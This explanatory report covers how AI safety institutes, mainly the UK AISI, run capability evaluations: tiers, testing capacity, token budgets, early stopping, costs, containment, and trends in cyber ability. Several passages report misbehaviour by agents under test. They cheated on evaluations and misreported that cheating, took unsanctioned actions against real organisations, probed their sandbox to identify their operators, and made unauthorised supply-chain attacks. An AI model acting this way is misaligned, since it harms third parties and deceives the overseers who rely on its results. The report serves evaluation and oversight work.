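The human studies in tier 3 measure how much a model helps people. One group might attempt a task with the model and another with only a search engine. The tasks have to be harmless but similar enough to dangerous work for the results to be informative. Recruiting people and designing fair comparisons take time, so an institute can run these studies for only a few risks.

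If "several weeks" means three to five, testing a model in all three tiers in turn takes five to nine weeks. A developer about to launch a product may not wait that long. The UK institute has therefore considered doing most of its testing on "proxy" models, earlier versions that resemble the one the developer plans to release. But it said that how similar a proxy must be is an open scientific question.

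The institute also saves time by preparing before it gets a model. It designs and reviews the tests, decides how to score them, and drafts the report's structure. Staff still have to adapt prompts and tools once they have the model, but they don't have to settle basic questions of method as the launch date approaches.

If the automated tests in the first tier miss a dangerous ability, perhaps because the model had too little computing power to show it, nobody starts the deeper tests. In 2024 the institute didn't know how often this would happen. A sensible check would be to put a few unremarkable models through tier 2 anyway and count how often the specialists find something the automated tests missed.

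These times come from a 2024 pilot that the institute called a work in progress, so they are only a rough guide to its current practice. By 2025 its specialists were probing models both before and after release, which means the deepest work no longer has to be finished before a launch. In 2026 it released optstop, a tool that ends an automated test once the result is precise enough and uses more computing where the result is still uncertain.

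Other changes have made quick tests slower. In July 2026 the institute reported that models had cheated in all of its cyber ability evaluations. A high automated score might therefore mean that the model found a way around the task, so someone has to check what it did. The institute has released software to help staff follow an agent's work, but even tier 1 now probably needs more human judgement than the 2024 description suggests.

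### How quickly the queue grows

An invented example shows how these times limit an institute. Suppose five developers each release a model every six weeks. Every model goes through tier 1, which takes one team 1.5 weeks. Of all models, 40 percent also need tier 2, which takes a team two weeks, and 10 percent need tier 3, which takes five. The average work per model is:

1.5 + (0.4 × 2) + (0.1 × 5) = 2.8 team-weeks

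Five models therefore require 14 team-weeks of work every six weeks, or the full time of about 2.3 teams. An institute with three teams has 18 team-weeks available in that time, so its teams are busy 78 percent of the time. The table shows what happens when one assumption changes.

| Situation | Teams needed | Teams available | Load |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steady releases | 2.3 | 3 | 78% |
| All five developers release twice as often | 4.7 | 3 | 156% |
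| One developer releases four models in seven weeks | 3.5 | 3 | 116% |
| One team becomes unavailable | 2.3 | 2 | 117% |

When releases double, the institute falls behind by 10 team-weeks every six weeks. It could put all ten models through tier 1, which would take 15 of its 18 team-weeks, but that would leave only three team-weeks for deeper tests that need 13. The institute could then report that it had tested every model, but it would have done less than a quarter of the follow-up work needed based on its results.

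A single developer can also overload it. If one of the five released four models in seven weeks while the others kept to their usual pace, the load would rise to 116 percent. But closely related models may need less work. If one of the four needed the average amount of work and the other three raised no concerns in tier 1, the load would be 97 percent.

Models that arrive together cause delays even when the yearly total stays the same. Suppose all five developers release a model in the same week. The three teams finish tier 1 on three models after 1.5 weeks and find that two need tier 2. If two teams start tier 2 at once, they finish after 3.5 weeks, but the remaining team doesn't complete tier 1 on the fifth model until week 4.5. If the institute instead finishes tier 1 on every model first, it has all the tier 1 results after three weeks, but one of the tier 2 tests doesn't finish until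 week five. The institute has to choose between following up a known concern and taking a first look at a model that might be worse.

Spare capacity also nearly disappears whenever a model needs tier 3. In the example, this happens about once every 12 weeks and occupies one team for five of them. The other two teams then handle all the tier 1 and tier 2 work, which keeps them 96 percent busy. The institute would therefore be close to its limit for about five weeks in every 12, even though its average load is 78 percent.

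The UK institute faced a situation like the one in the last row of the table. In August 2026 it reported that AI agents had acted against real people and organisations during one of its cyber tests. It paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations, and several teams worked on tighter internet controls and live monitoring of tests. It could not resume most evaluation activity until around the start of October, according to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). Testing didn't stop completely, as the institute published some work on new models in the meantime.

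A real institute would probably run short of testing capacity sooner than this example suggests, because the calculation assumes that any team can do any test. A biologist can't take over a network attack exercise, so the cyber specialists might have a long queue while the biology team has time to spare.

### Does a test of one version apply to the next?

The Ada Lovelace Institute has questioned whether such tests are very informative. In 2024 it argued that small changes to a product can alter a model's behaviour unpredictably and may override its safety features, so a test of an early version might reveal little about the one that millions of people later use. It called this a "bait-and-switch" risk. It also argued that testing a model alone is a poor guide to the safety of an app built on it, because the app's safety depends on who uses it and for what.

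The UK institute's *The AI Safety Institute reflects on its first year* (2024) states that AISI's tests are not safety certificates and that AISI never endorses a model. This avoids a false claim of safety, but it doesn't show that a test remains useful after the model changes.

Institutes can learn more by repeating the same kinds of test on successive models, as AISI has done since 2023. According to its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025), models in late 2023 completed less than 5 percent of software tasks that take a person an hour, and by 2025 they completed more than 40 percent. The government could not have predicted much about the next model from any single result, but the series gave it good reason to expect further improvement.

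The institute also asks developers for both the model they plan to release and a version that doesn't refuse harmful requests. Tests of the second version measure what the model can do without refusals. Those results remain valid if the developer later changes the model's refusals, although new tools or further training might invalidate them. Results about safeguards are more easily invalidated by later changes, and the bait-and-switch criticism applies most directly to them.

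Behaviour can also get worse from one model to the next. In September 2026 the institute reported that GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorised attacks on software supply chains in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models. Anyone who relied on the earlier models' results would have been too optimistic about the new one. The case supports the Ada Lovelace Institute's warning about versions and shows that repeating a test can catch such changes.

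Repeat testing doesn't address the criticism about products, because a general test can't show whether a medical assistant gives patients safe advice or how staff respond to it. The Ada Lovelace Institute wanted the UK institute to work with sector regulators, and wanted the law to give them powers to demand access and block releases. It noted that established safety regulators often cost more than £100 million a year to run, well above the UK institute's current budget. CEPA quotes a more recent and warmer assessment by the Ada Lovelace Institute, which praised the UK institute's "world-leading work".

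A narrower remedy for the version problem is to test each model again after release and compare the results with the earlier ones. Institutes can do this without special permission by using the same public access as any customer, but they need staff for it. In the example with three teams, repeating all of tier 1 once for every model would raise the load from 78 to 119 percent, while a half-week check of the safeguards alone would raise it to 92 percent.

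## How much to spend on each test

Testers largely decide what a test of an AI agent will cost, because they choose the number of tasks, the number of attempts at each, and the token budget, which caps how much text the model may read and write during one attempt. A token is a fragment of text, usually a little shorter than a word. An institute with a queue of models has good reason to keep the token budget small, but in 2026 the UK institute published evidence that small budgets make the newest models look much weaker than they are, at least in hacking and mathematics.

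### Why a cheap test can mislead

When an attempt runs out of tokens, the tester records a failure, whether the model was incapable of the task or close to finishing it.

The budget for each test used to matter less because older models lost track of what they had done or couldn't recover from a mistake, so a longer attempt usually cost more and failed anyway. In March 2026, AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reported that this had changed around November 2025. The UK institute worked with Irregular, a company that tests AI models' hacking abilities, and found that recent models could make good use of budgets 10 to 50 times larger than testers typically allowed.

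In AISI's tests, the success rate rose by roughly the same amount each time the token budget doubled. AISI illustrates this with a model that succeeds 5 percent of the time with 2 million tokens and might reach 30 percent with 50 million. That is between four and five doublings, each adding a little over 5 percentage points. The first doubling takes 2 million extra tokens per attempt, and the last takes 25 million. Each further gain takes about twice as many extra tokens as the one before, but the gains don't stop at any obvious point.

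Readers of a published score often can't tell whether the budget was adequate. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) looked at 61 sources, including developers' own announcements, that reported results on five well-known tests. Of these, 42 (69 percent) gave no token budget.

### What the UK institute's study found

McFadyen and colleagues, who work mainly at the UK institute, tested six models that OpenAI and Anthropic had released between May 2025 and March 2026. They used five public tests, covering software engineering, mathematics, medicine and expert knowledge, with budgets of 5 to 30 million tokens per attempt. When a model's working history became too long, the software replaced the older part with the model's own summary of it. Models could submit up to 999 answers per attempt. Each model attempted every task five times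 with feedback on whether its answers were right and five times without.

The paper also includes earlier results from two of the institute's hacking tests, which covered a partly different set of models. One was a set of short, separate tasks with a limit of 50 million tokens, and the other was the simulated 32-step network attack mentioned earlier, with a limit of 100 million. The paper uses 71 of the short tasks, while AISI's blog post about the research, *More compute, more capability*, covers 78.

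About 8 percent of the short hacking tasks took models at least 10 million tokens to solve, and some took up to 50 million. The token budget had a larger effect on estimates of a model's time horizon, which is the length of task, measured in skilled human working time, that it completes at a stated success rate (here 80 percent). For the best models, AISI estimated a horizon of roughly 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens per task and 14 hours with 50 million. An official who saw only the result for 2.5 million tokens might conclude that an attacker could delegate a morning's work to the model, when the attacker could delegate more than a full working day.

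A small token budget leads testers to underestimate agents on long tasks first, because an agent tends to need more tokens for work that would take a person longer. As a rule of thumb, AISI suggests thousands of tokens for a task that takes a person a minute, millions for an hour and billions for a week. This rule is steeper than the trend the institute fitted to its data, in which the number of tokens grows with human time to the power of 0.7 to 1.0. On that trend, an hour-long task should need 18 to 60 times as many tokens as a one-minute task, rather than a thousand times as many. No model finished the simulated 20-hour network attack with fewer than 30 million tokens.

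Results on the five public tests varied more. The table shows how much the average score rose when McFadyen and colleagues increased the budget from the upper end of what testers usually allow to their study's limit.

| Test | Usual budget (tokens) | Study's budget (tokens) | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 percentage points |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 percentage points |
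| TerminalBench (software) | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 percentage points |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software) | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 percentage points |
| HealthBench (medicine) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 points on the test's own scale |

Tokens still matter in software tests, where the gains were small because testers already allow generous budgets. Performance on these tests rose by about 25 percent when the institute compared 1 million tokens with 10 million. The mathematics result is less certain than it looks, because it depends on only 12 tasks and the gain varied greatly between models.

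HealthBench is the exception, because a budget more than 600 times the usual one added almost nothing. All six models levelled off within the usual 16,000 tokens. AISI suggests that extra tokens help most when an agent can check its own work, for example by running code. A model answering a medical question has no comparable check. The plateau may also be partly due to the test, since another language model graded the answers and may have been unable to recognise further improvement.

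Splitting the token budget across several attempts improved the medical results. McFadyen and colleagues compared one long attempt with ten short ones that used the same total budget, and counted a success if any attempt scored above the median. The success rate rose from 50 percent with one attempt to 78 percent with ten. This scoring is generous for medical advice, because a patient who received ten answers wouldn't know which was best. Models also tended to reach a good answer and then make it worse, so their scores fell when only the first or last answer counted.

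The benefit of a larger budget can vary even within one field. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) found that a larger budget raised the success rate on a test of attacking computer systems but did not meaningfully improve results on a test of defending them. An institute can therefore save money by checking where scores on each kind of test level off, instead of giving every test the same large budget. It should repeat the check from time to time, because newer models generally benefit more from extra tokens than older ones.

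### The price of a larger budget

Suppose an institute gives a model ten attempts at each of 78 hacking tasks. The 780 attempts would use up to 1.95 billion tokens with a budget of 2.5 million per attempt, or up to 39 billion with a budget of 50 million.

The institute's own spending gives a realistic price for these tokens. In March 2026, AISI reported that attempts limited to 50 million tokens cost about $10 on average and always less than $60. Some attempts at the hardest tasks presumably used all 50 million tokens, which implies a price of less than $1.20 per million.

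| | 2.5 million tokens per attempt | 50 million tokens per attempt |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts | 780 | 780 |
| Maximum tokens | 1.95 billion | 39 billion |
| Maximum cost at $1.20 per million | $2,340 | $46,800 |

The larger test would probably cost much less than the maximum, because a model that succeeds early doesn't use the rest of its budget. At the institute's average of $10 per attempt, the test would cost $7,800. Harder tasks would cost more, since more attempts would run to the limit.

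Estimates based on list prices can be very different from the real cost. Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026) lists a price of $15 per million tokens of input for Claude Opus 4.1, an older Anthropic model, and $0.10 for Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash. At those rates, 39 billion tokens of input would cost $585,000 with Claude and $3,900 with Gemini. The higher figure ignores discounts for repeated text, which matter a lot here because an agent rereads much of its history at every step. An institute that budgets from list prices could therefore conclude that it can't afford a test that would actually cost less than $50,000.

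The number of attempts matters as much as their length. The Holistic Agent Leaderboard, an academic project that compares AI agents, spent about $40,000 on 21,730 attempts across nine models and nine tests, or less than $2 per attempt. Hugging Face estimates that running the full set eight times to get statistically credible results would cost about $320,000. The leaderboard has paused tests of new models to work on reliability.

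Customers need to see repeated attempts because an agent that succeeds once may not do so consistently. On one customer-service test, the success rate could fall from 60 percent on a single attempt to 25 percent when the agent had to succeed eight times in a row. An institute looking for dangerous abilities repeats a task for a different reason, which is that an attacker can try many times and needs only one success. If a model succeeds on 5 percent of its attempts, the chance of at least one success is 40 percent in ten attempts and reaches 90 percent after about 45.

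Spending more on a test doesn't always make it more informative. In one of the leaderboard's web-browsing tests, one agent completed 40 percent of tasks at a cost of $1,577, while another with a different model and software completed 42 percent for $171. Before paying for a larger token budget, an institute should check that the software around the model isn't wasting the current one.

### Choosing a budget

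An institute can compare small and large budgets by running a test once with a high token limit. If it records how many tokens the model had used when it first succeeded, it can work out the success rate at every lower limit. McFadyen and colleagues drew their curves this way and recommend that testers publish such curves instead of single scores. The low end of each curve also shows what someone with little money could do with the model.

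The institute can also use the curve to judge whether the limit was high enough. McFadyen and colleagues measured how much the score rose over the final doubling of the budget, and described the remaining growth as weak if, at that rate, a tenfold increase in the budget would add less than one percentage point. By this measure, all ten models that attempted the short hacking tasks were still improving at 50 million tokens, as were three of the five in the simulated network attack at 100 million. Even the 39-billion-token test priced above would therefore give only a lower bound on what these models can do.

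Irregular has proposed another guide, the cost per success, which is the total cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. It is high when the budget per attempt is too small for many successes, falls as the budget grows, and rises again once most of the extra tokens go to attempts that have already gone wrong. For example, if 100 attempts at $1 each produced 2 successes, 100 at $4 produced 20, and 100 at $10 produced 25, the cost per success would be $50, $20 and $40 respectively.

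AISI suggests using the lowest point of this curve to avoid overspending. That makes sense for judging whether an attack would be worth an attacker's money. But the $4 budget in the example misses a fifth of the successes found with $10, and some of those may be on tasks that no model had solved before. A government worried about well-funded attackers needs to know about those successes too.

A tester can also choose whether to use a fixed number of tokens on one long attempt or split them among several shorter ones. Short attempts work well for questions a model can answer quickly. On Humanity's Last Exam, splitting the study's full budget of 5 million tokens among ten attempts raised the success rate from 42 to 61 percent. On FrontierMath the rate rose by less than 3 percentage points, and three of the four newest models did worse with ten short attempts than with one long one. Since newer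 models generally gain less from splitting, an institute that must choose should probably favour long attempts for hacking and mathematics.

The UK institute now tests models at several token budgets and is trying to define "minimum informative budgets", the smallest budgets beyond which extra tokens don't reveal that the model can do harder tasks. It is also developing ways to forecast the results of large-budget tests from smaller ones. Until those forecasts are reliable, institutes could sensibly save tokens by reserving the largest budgets for tasks the model failed with a smaller one, and for the models that matter most under the testing tiers described earlier.

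### Stopping a test early

An institute can also save money by making fewer attempts. This is the purpose of optstop, the UK institute's tool for ending tests early. Pilditch (2026), in *Knowing When to Stop*, explains the method. As results come in, the tool calculates a credible interval, a range that probably contains the model's true success rate. It then applies two stopping rules:

- **Precision:** stop when the interval is narrow enough. In the main experiment, the target was a 97 percent interval less than 5 percentage points wide.
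- **Stabilisation:** stop when the interval has almost ceased to narrow, even if it is still wider than the target.

The tool applies these rules both to repeated attempts at one task and to the whole group of tasks. If neither rule takes effect, the test runs to its planned end.

Pilditch tried the optstop tool in nine settings, combining three kinds of scoring with low, medium and high performance. Each test had about 200 tasks, with ten attempts per task. Pilditch ran every test in full and then worked out where the tool would have stopped it. The tool would have saved between 57 and 97 percent of attempts and changed scores by 0.6 percentage points on average and 2.2 at most. It would have saved less on pass-or-fail tests, 59 to 84 percent, because a pass or fail gives less information than a detailed mark.

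Stopping early is riskiest when a model rarely succeeds. After a long run of failures, the interval around its estimated success rate looks narrow, but the next attempt might reveal a dangerous ability. When the estimated rate is below 1 percent, optstop therefore treats the interval as five times wider than it is. If the target width is 5 percentage points, the actual interval must be less than 1 point wide before the precision rule stops the test.

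This guard had no effect in the main experiment, where the lowest success rate was about 5 percent, but Pilditch tested it separately. Under the guard, a model that succeeds 3 percent of the time gets no extra attempts, even though that rate could be alarming if the task is a serious cyberattack and each attempt costs $10. An institute can raise the threshold for such tasks.

Test results can also look more precise than they are. In a simulation of pass-or-fail tests, intervals that should have contained the true value 94 percent of the time did so only about 80 percent of the time. Pilditch attributes this to limited data rather than a fault in the statistical model, but an institute still shouldn't treat a narrow interval as proof that a success rate is below a danger threshold.

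The savings may be much smaller for long agent tests. Pilditch's tests used public benchmarks with 2,000 planned attempts, whereas the hacking test priced above has 780. With a success rate near 50 percent, 780 independent attempts give a 97 percent interval almost 8 points wide, so only the stabilisation rule could stop the test early, not a 5-point precision rule. The simulated network attack has even fewer attempts to save, since each model makes only five at a single task.

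Stopping early can also save a smaller share of tokens than of attempts. Optstop tends to stop repeating tasks that a model solves reliably, because they are easy to measure, but these tasks use fewer tokens since successful attempts end early. Tasks that the model almost never solves use their whole budget, and the guard keeps repeating them. Still, AISI argues in *Optimal stopping* that even a modest saving is worthwhile when each attempt uses many tokens. Cutting 10 percent of the tokens from the 39-billion-token test would save 3.9 billion, twice what the whole small-budget test uses.

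Hugging Face reports that researchers have cut the computing needed for simple question-and-answer tests by a factor of 100 to 200 while keeping nearly the same ranking of models, but the best reduction it reports for agent tests is a factor of 2 to 3.5. The method behind that smaller reduction keeps only tasks that earlier attempts solved 30 to 70 percent of the time. This works for ranking models, but it discards the tasks that no model has yet solved, where a safety institute would hope to first see a new danger.

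Institutes can adopt optstop cautiously by applying it to finished tests or by running it in "shadow mode", which reports what the tool would have saved while the full test continues. But neither the tool nor more repetition can correct for a token budget that is too small, because a thousand short attempts give a precise estimate only of what the model can do in a short attempt.

### Reading what the model did

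Small budgets make models look weaker, but cheating, such as finding the answer online, can make them look stronger. Every model the UK institute checked tried to cheat at times, and the rate was 14.1 percent for GPT-5.4, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*.

Asking a model whether it cheated isn't reliable. In AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, models didn't consistently acknowledge their attempts to cheat, and described them as wrong less than half of the time. Their written reasoning often didn't mention the cheating either. The institute therefore uses a second language model to search the transcripts, the full records of what each agent wrote and did. Because this monitor can miss cases, staff also read transcripts before the institute publishes a result. The institute says that, to the best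 of its knowledge, no successful cheating remains in its published results.

The US center has the same problem. When it was still called CAISI, it built an AI tool to search transcripts of its past tests. The tool found some agents that had obtained solutions they weren't meant to see, and others that had satisfied the automatic grader without doing the task properly. Staff then confirmed each successful case by hand.

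Institutes also need to check failed attempts. Hugging Face reports that errors in the test environment occurred in roughly 40 percent of attempts on two of the Holistic Agent Leaderboard's tests. If nobody reads the transcripts, an institute could conclude that a model is safe when the test was broken.

This reading can cost more than the computing. If a specialist spent 15 minutes on each of the 780 attempts, the reading would take 195 hours, or about five weeks of full-time work. At the $350,000 a year that IFP allows for a technical post, and assuming 1,800 working hours a year, that time would cost about $38,000, compared with about $7,800 for computing at the UK institute's average. If an automated monitor flagged 14 percent of the attempts and staff read only those, the reading would take about 27 hours and cost $5,300, but the institute would be relying on the monitor to catch nearly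 everything.

Fifteen minutes may also be too little for a long attempt, so a larger token budget probably requires more staff time too. AISI warns that checking for cheating delays results and that pressure to keep pace with releases may leave too little time for it. Cheating can at worst invalidate a test, and it seriously affected an evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI agents.

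McFadyen and colleagues used the same simple, general set-up for every model, which makes the comparison fair but probably doesn't show the most each model can do. An institute that buys more tokens may still underestimate a model if it doesn't also pay specialists to adapt its tools to that model.

### Keeping the model contained

Agents that can run code need a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits their access to other systems. In 2025, the UK's AISI released free software for building sandboxes, described in *The Inspect Sandboxing Toolkit*. But a sandbox takes continuing work. In April 2026, AISI reported that an agent in a sandbox on its own research platform had identified the institute by name and inferred who one of its human operators was, despite the initial countermeasures.

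The incident in which agents acted against real people and organisations was much more serious. In July 2026, the institute was comparing two simulated networks in 122 runs with seven models when its security staff noticed unusual data leaving a test system. AISI's *Incident Report* lists 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of the runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. Staff stopped the tests and isolated the machines within about an hour of the alert, but the activity had begun three days earlier. The investigation found no evidence of real-world harm, but the institute thought that in several cases the agents had come close to succeeding and that only human vigilance had stopped them.

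The institute had deliberately given the agents open internet access, so they hadn't broken out of their sandbox. It had also switched off the developers' filters against hacking, to see what a capable attacker might achieve. It hadn't told the agents how they could use the internet, and in some runs, mistakes in the instructions led the agent to believe that the task had no legitimate solution. The institute had accepted the risk of internet access with earlier models, and admits that it didn't reconsider quickly enough as models improved.

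Longer attempts, internet access and disabled filters make a hacking test a better measure of a model's full ability, but they also give a persistent agent more time and more ways to do damage. An institute that raises its token budgets should therefore expect to spend more on containment too.

Isolation can fail through simple mistakes too. OpenAI (2026) described a separate incident at Irregular, where a configuration error gave agents internet access they weren't supposed to have. The test's fictional target had the same name as a real website, which a model then attacked. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* attributes the choice of name to a human mistake.

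The UK institute promised three changes before resuming the tests that it had paused after its own incident. By 1 October, AISI had made all three, with help from the National Cyber Security Centre:

- **Internet access:** staff must justify it for each test, and finer controls limit what an agent can reach.
- **Live monitoring:** software watches a test as it runs and can flag or block actions outside its scope. In July, the institute had relied on general security monitoring that wasn't designed for this.
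- **Test design:** staff assume that a capable model may exceed its instructions, and check that each task has a legitimate solution.

The institute hasn't published the cost of this work, but it took several teams about nine weeks. If ten people had worked on it full-time, their time would have cost about $600,000 at IFP's rate. That would pay for the computing in nearly 13 of the 50-million-token tests described above, even at the maximum price. The institute also had to investigate the incident and audit past tests for similar behaviour. The loss of testing capacity may have mattered more than the money, since the pause affected the tests of the most dangerous abilities.

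The new controls will also take up staff time on an ongoing basis, because someone has to decide which sites an agent may reach, maintain the monitoring and respond to its alerts. False alarms could interrupt long attempts and waste the tokens already used on them. Tight controls could make a model look weaker by denying it tools that a real attacker would have. An institute could reduce this problem by putting approved copies of those tools inside the sandbox, but staff would have to keep them up to date.

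Later in October, AISI (2026) concluded that a test environment must prevent harm whether or not the model behaves as expected. Developers also care about containment, and they decide whether an institute can test a model with its filters off. In August, OpenAI announced a review of how it handles outside testers' requests for internet access or weaker safeguards, and of the monitoring and isolation it expects from them. An institute with poor containment may therefore lose the access it needs for its most informative tests.

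## Monitoring capabilities between releases

An institute that loses early access to a company's models can still test them once they are on sale, and can plan this work a year ahead without waiting for the developer's invitation. Attackers can also use the models by then, so monitoring is most useful when the institute measures each model quickly and can tell from the results what is likely to come next.

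### Repeating the same tests

The most basic way for an institute to monitor capabilities is to run a fixed set of tests on every notable public model. The UK institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025 compiled two years of such results from more than 30 systems. Each model normally attempted each task ten times, and the institute plotted the best score any model had reached by each date.

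Models' scores rose in every field. On apprentice-level hacking tasks, the average success rate rose from just over 10 percent in early 2024 to 50 percent in late 2025. On tests of the skills a model would need to copy itself onto other computers, the success rate rose from 5 percent in 2023 to 60 percent in 2025. On open-ended biology questions, models scored below people with PhDs in 2022 and up to 60 percent above them by 2025.

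Because the tasks stay the same, a rising score can come from better scaffolding but not from easier questions. On a public software test in late 2024, the best outside scaffolds raised the success rate of leading models by almost 40 percent. An institute that always uses the same simple scaffold gets a clean comparison between models but misses these gains, so it should occasionally retest an existing model with the best scaffold available.

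The scores also don't show how much harm will follow. AISI had no evidence that models were trying to copy themselves unprompted, even as they became better at the skills involved.

### How fast hacking ability is growing

To turn test results into a trend, AISI first assigns each of its short hacking tasks a length, the time a human expert would need to complete it. It timed experts on over a third of the tasks and relied on expert estimates for the rest. It then calculates each model's time horizon, the task length at which the model would succeed 80 percent of the time, using at most 2.5 million tokens per task. For Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, this was 16 minutes. Finally, it fits an exponential curve to the time horizons of the best models at each date to calculate how long the horizon takes to double.

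The *Frontier AI Trends Report* put the doubling time at about eight months and called this an upper bound, so progress might have been faster. By February 2026, the institute's internal estimate was 4.7 months, counting from late 2024, when reasoning models emerged. (These models work through a problem step by step before answering.) The new figure became public in May, in AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*

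The 4.7-month estimate doesn't depend heavily on any one model. When AISI left out one model at a time, the result stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months. It also calculated a doubling time of 4.2 months from METR's results on software tasks, which are related to hacking but broader.

Lyptus Research, an AI safety research firm, produced a somewhat slower estimate. Working with ten security professionals, it found that hacking horizons had doubled every 5.7 months since 2024, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*. It gave models up to 2 million tokens and used a 50 percent success rate. Measured from 2019, the doubling time was 9.8 months, so the result depends heavily on the starting date. A difference in the periods covered could also explain some of the apparent acceleration between AISI's two estimates, if the earlier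 one included more models from before late 2024.

Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, both from April 2026, did much better than the trend predicted, so even the 4.7-month estimate soon looked too slow. AISI couldn't tell whether these results were an isolated jump or the start of a faster trend, and it warns against treating the curve as a forecast.

### How often to measure

If ability doubles every *d* months, it grows by a factor of 2^(*t*/*d*) in *t* months. The table compares AISI's two estimates with the fastest rate AISI found when it left out one model.

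| Time since the last measurement | Doubling every 8 months | Doubling every 4.7 months | Doubling every 4.1 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 1.3-fold | 1.6-fold | 1.7-fold |
| 6 months | 1.7-fold | 2.4-fold | 2.8-fold |
| 12 months | 2.8-fold | 5.9-fold | 7.6-fold |

Suppose the best public model can complete hacking tasks that take an expert one hour. If that length doubles every 4.7 months, an official relying on a year-old measurement would still be planning for one-hour tasks when models could complete tasks that take an expert nearly six hours. If the measurement were three months old, the true figure would be about an hour and a half.

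An institute can also choose how often to measure based on the error it is willing to accept. To keep growth between measurements below a factor of *k*, it has to measure at least every *d* × log₂(*k*) months, where *d* is the doubling time in months. With a 4.7-month doubling time, it has to measure every 4.7 months for a factor of 2 and about every 2.7 months for a factor of 1.5. If running the tests and reporting the results takes a month, a quarterly measurement is four months old before the next one replaces it, and horizons have grown 1.8-fold.

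Quarterly measurement therefore seems about right for the trend. Horizons grow only about 16 percent in a month, and uncertainty in the estimates could easily hide a change that small. An institute could measure slower-growing abilities less often, but AISI's doubling times cover only hacking and software, so it would have to estimate the pace in biology or persuasion separately.

Models improve in jumps, and a jump can come the week after a quarterly review, so an institute should test each notable model on release and use the quarterly review to update the trend. It should also retest models that change substantially. For example, after AISI first reported on Mythos Preview, it received a version saved later in development. That version completed both of AISI's simulated networks, including one that no model had finished before.

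The computing for this is cheap. AISI compares models over time using 70 short hacking tasks, with five attempts at each. These take at most 875 million tokens, or about $1,050 at the maximum price of $1.20 per million worked out earlier. Ten attempts at the simulated corporate network attack cost about $850 for Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6. An institute could run both on 20 models a year for less than $40,000. If one specialist spent two weeks on each model, the staff time would cost about $270,000 at IFP's rate. These sums would pay for a basic record of hacking ability, but not for the careful elicitation that shows the most a model can do.

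### How far open-weight models trail closed ones

The lag of an open-weight model is the time between the release of a closed model and that of an open-weight one with similar ability. In July 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put it at 4 to 7 months. Internal tests of open-weight models released between January and September 2025 had found a lag of 6 to 10 months.

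The lower figure comes from the 70 short tasks, which range in difficulty from those suited to a technically minded beginner to those requiring over ten years of experience. Z.ai's GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well as February's Claude Opus 4.6 at each of the four difficulty levels. DeepSeek V4 Pro did about as well as Opus 4.5, released five months earlier.

The higher figure comes from the 32-step simulated attack on a corporate network, where GLM-5.2 got about as far as Opus 4.5, released almost seven months earlier. AISI gives this result less weight because the institute has only a few simulated networks. AISI also couldn't tell whether a model got stuck because it lacked hacking skill or because it couldn't keep track of a long plan.

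DeepSeek V4 Pro did worse on the network than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months old and already behind the best models in hacking. DeepSeek's model must therefore have been more than seven months behind the best models there, so the range of 4 to 7 months describes the best open-weight model better than it describes DeepSeek's.

The comparison probably slightly understates the capabilities of open-weight models, because AISI didn't tune its set-up for them. Token budgets seem to affect this comparison less than they affect the trend. When AISI ran all 96 of its short tasks with 50 million tokens per attempt, each open-weight model still matched the same closed models.

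Open-weight models can trail the frontier by fewer months without being closer to it in ability. If the frontier's time horizon doubles every eight months and open-weight models are eight months behind, their time horizon is half as long. If it doubles every 4.7 months and they are 5.5 months behind, theirs is less than half as long. These examples roughly match the conditions of 2025 and early 2026, using the midpoints of AISI's two ranges. Defenders may therefore have had less time to prepare even though the gap in ability was no smaller.

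### Assessing foreign models

The US center, CAISI, has assessed a series of Chinese models. In November 2025, it found that Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 Thinking was the most capable Chinese model at its release but behind the leading American ones. It evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro the following April and GLM-5.2 in July.

CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) describes how these assessments work. The center downloaded the model's weights and ran them on its own cloud servers. It reproduced Z.ai's scores on two public tests to confirm it had set up the model correctly. It then tested the model's safeguards and its abilities in hacking, software, science and mathematics.

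The center places models on a common scale using item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates task difficulty and model ability together, so it can compare models that took partly different tests. A 400-point lead means ten times the odds of solving a task, so if the weaker model solves a task half of the time, the stronger one solves it about 91 percent of the time.

On this scale, GLM-5.2 was six months behind overall, matching GPT-5.2 from December 2025, and four months behind in hacking, matching Opus 4.6 from February 2026. The hacking result agrees with AISI's result on short tasks, although the two institutes used different tests.

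An independent assessment can also correct a developer's claims. Z.ai placed GLM-5.2 between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 on coding, but CAISI found it well below even Opus 4.6 on a private software test whose tasks could not have been in its training data.

The safeguard results would have been misleading if the center had used only one kind of test. GLM-5.2 refused most of 30 openly malicious hacking requests, but it never refused during ten tasks that involved building a working attack step by step without a stated criminal purpose.

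To measure the gap to the leading American models, the center tested non-public versions of Mythos Preview, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 without the filters that developers add around a model. An institute without such access might underestimate the American models because of refusals, and so report too short a lag.

### Why estimates of the lag differ

In October 2026, the research group Epoch AI estimated that open-weight models were 6 to 7 months behind in hacking (Barry, *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*). At first sight, this suggests that the gap had grown since AISI's July estimate.

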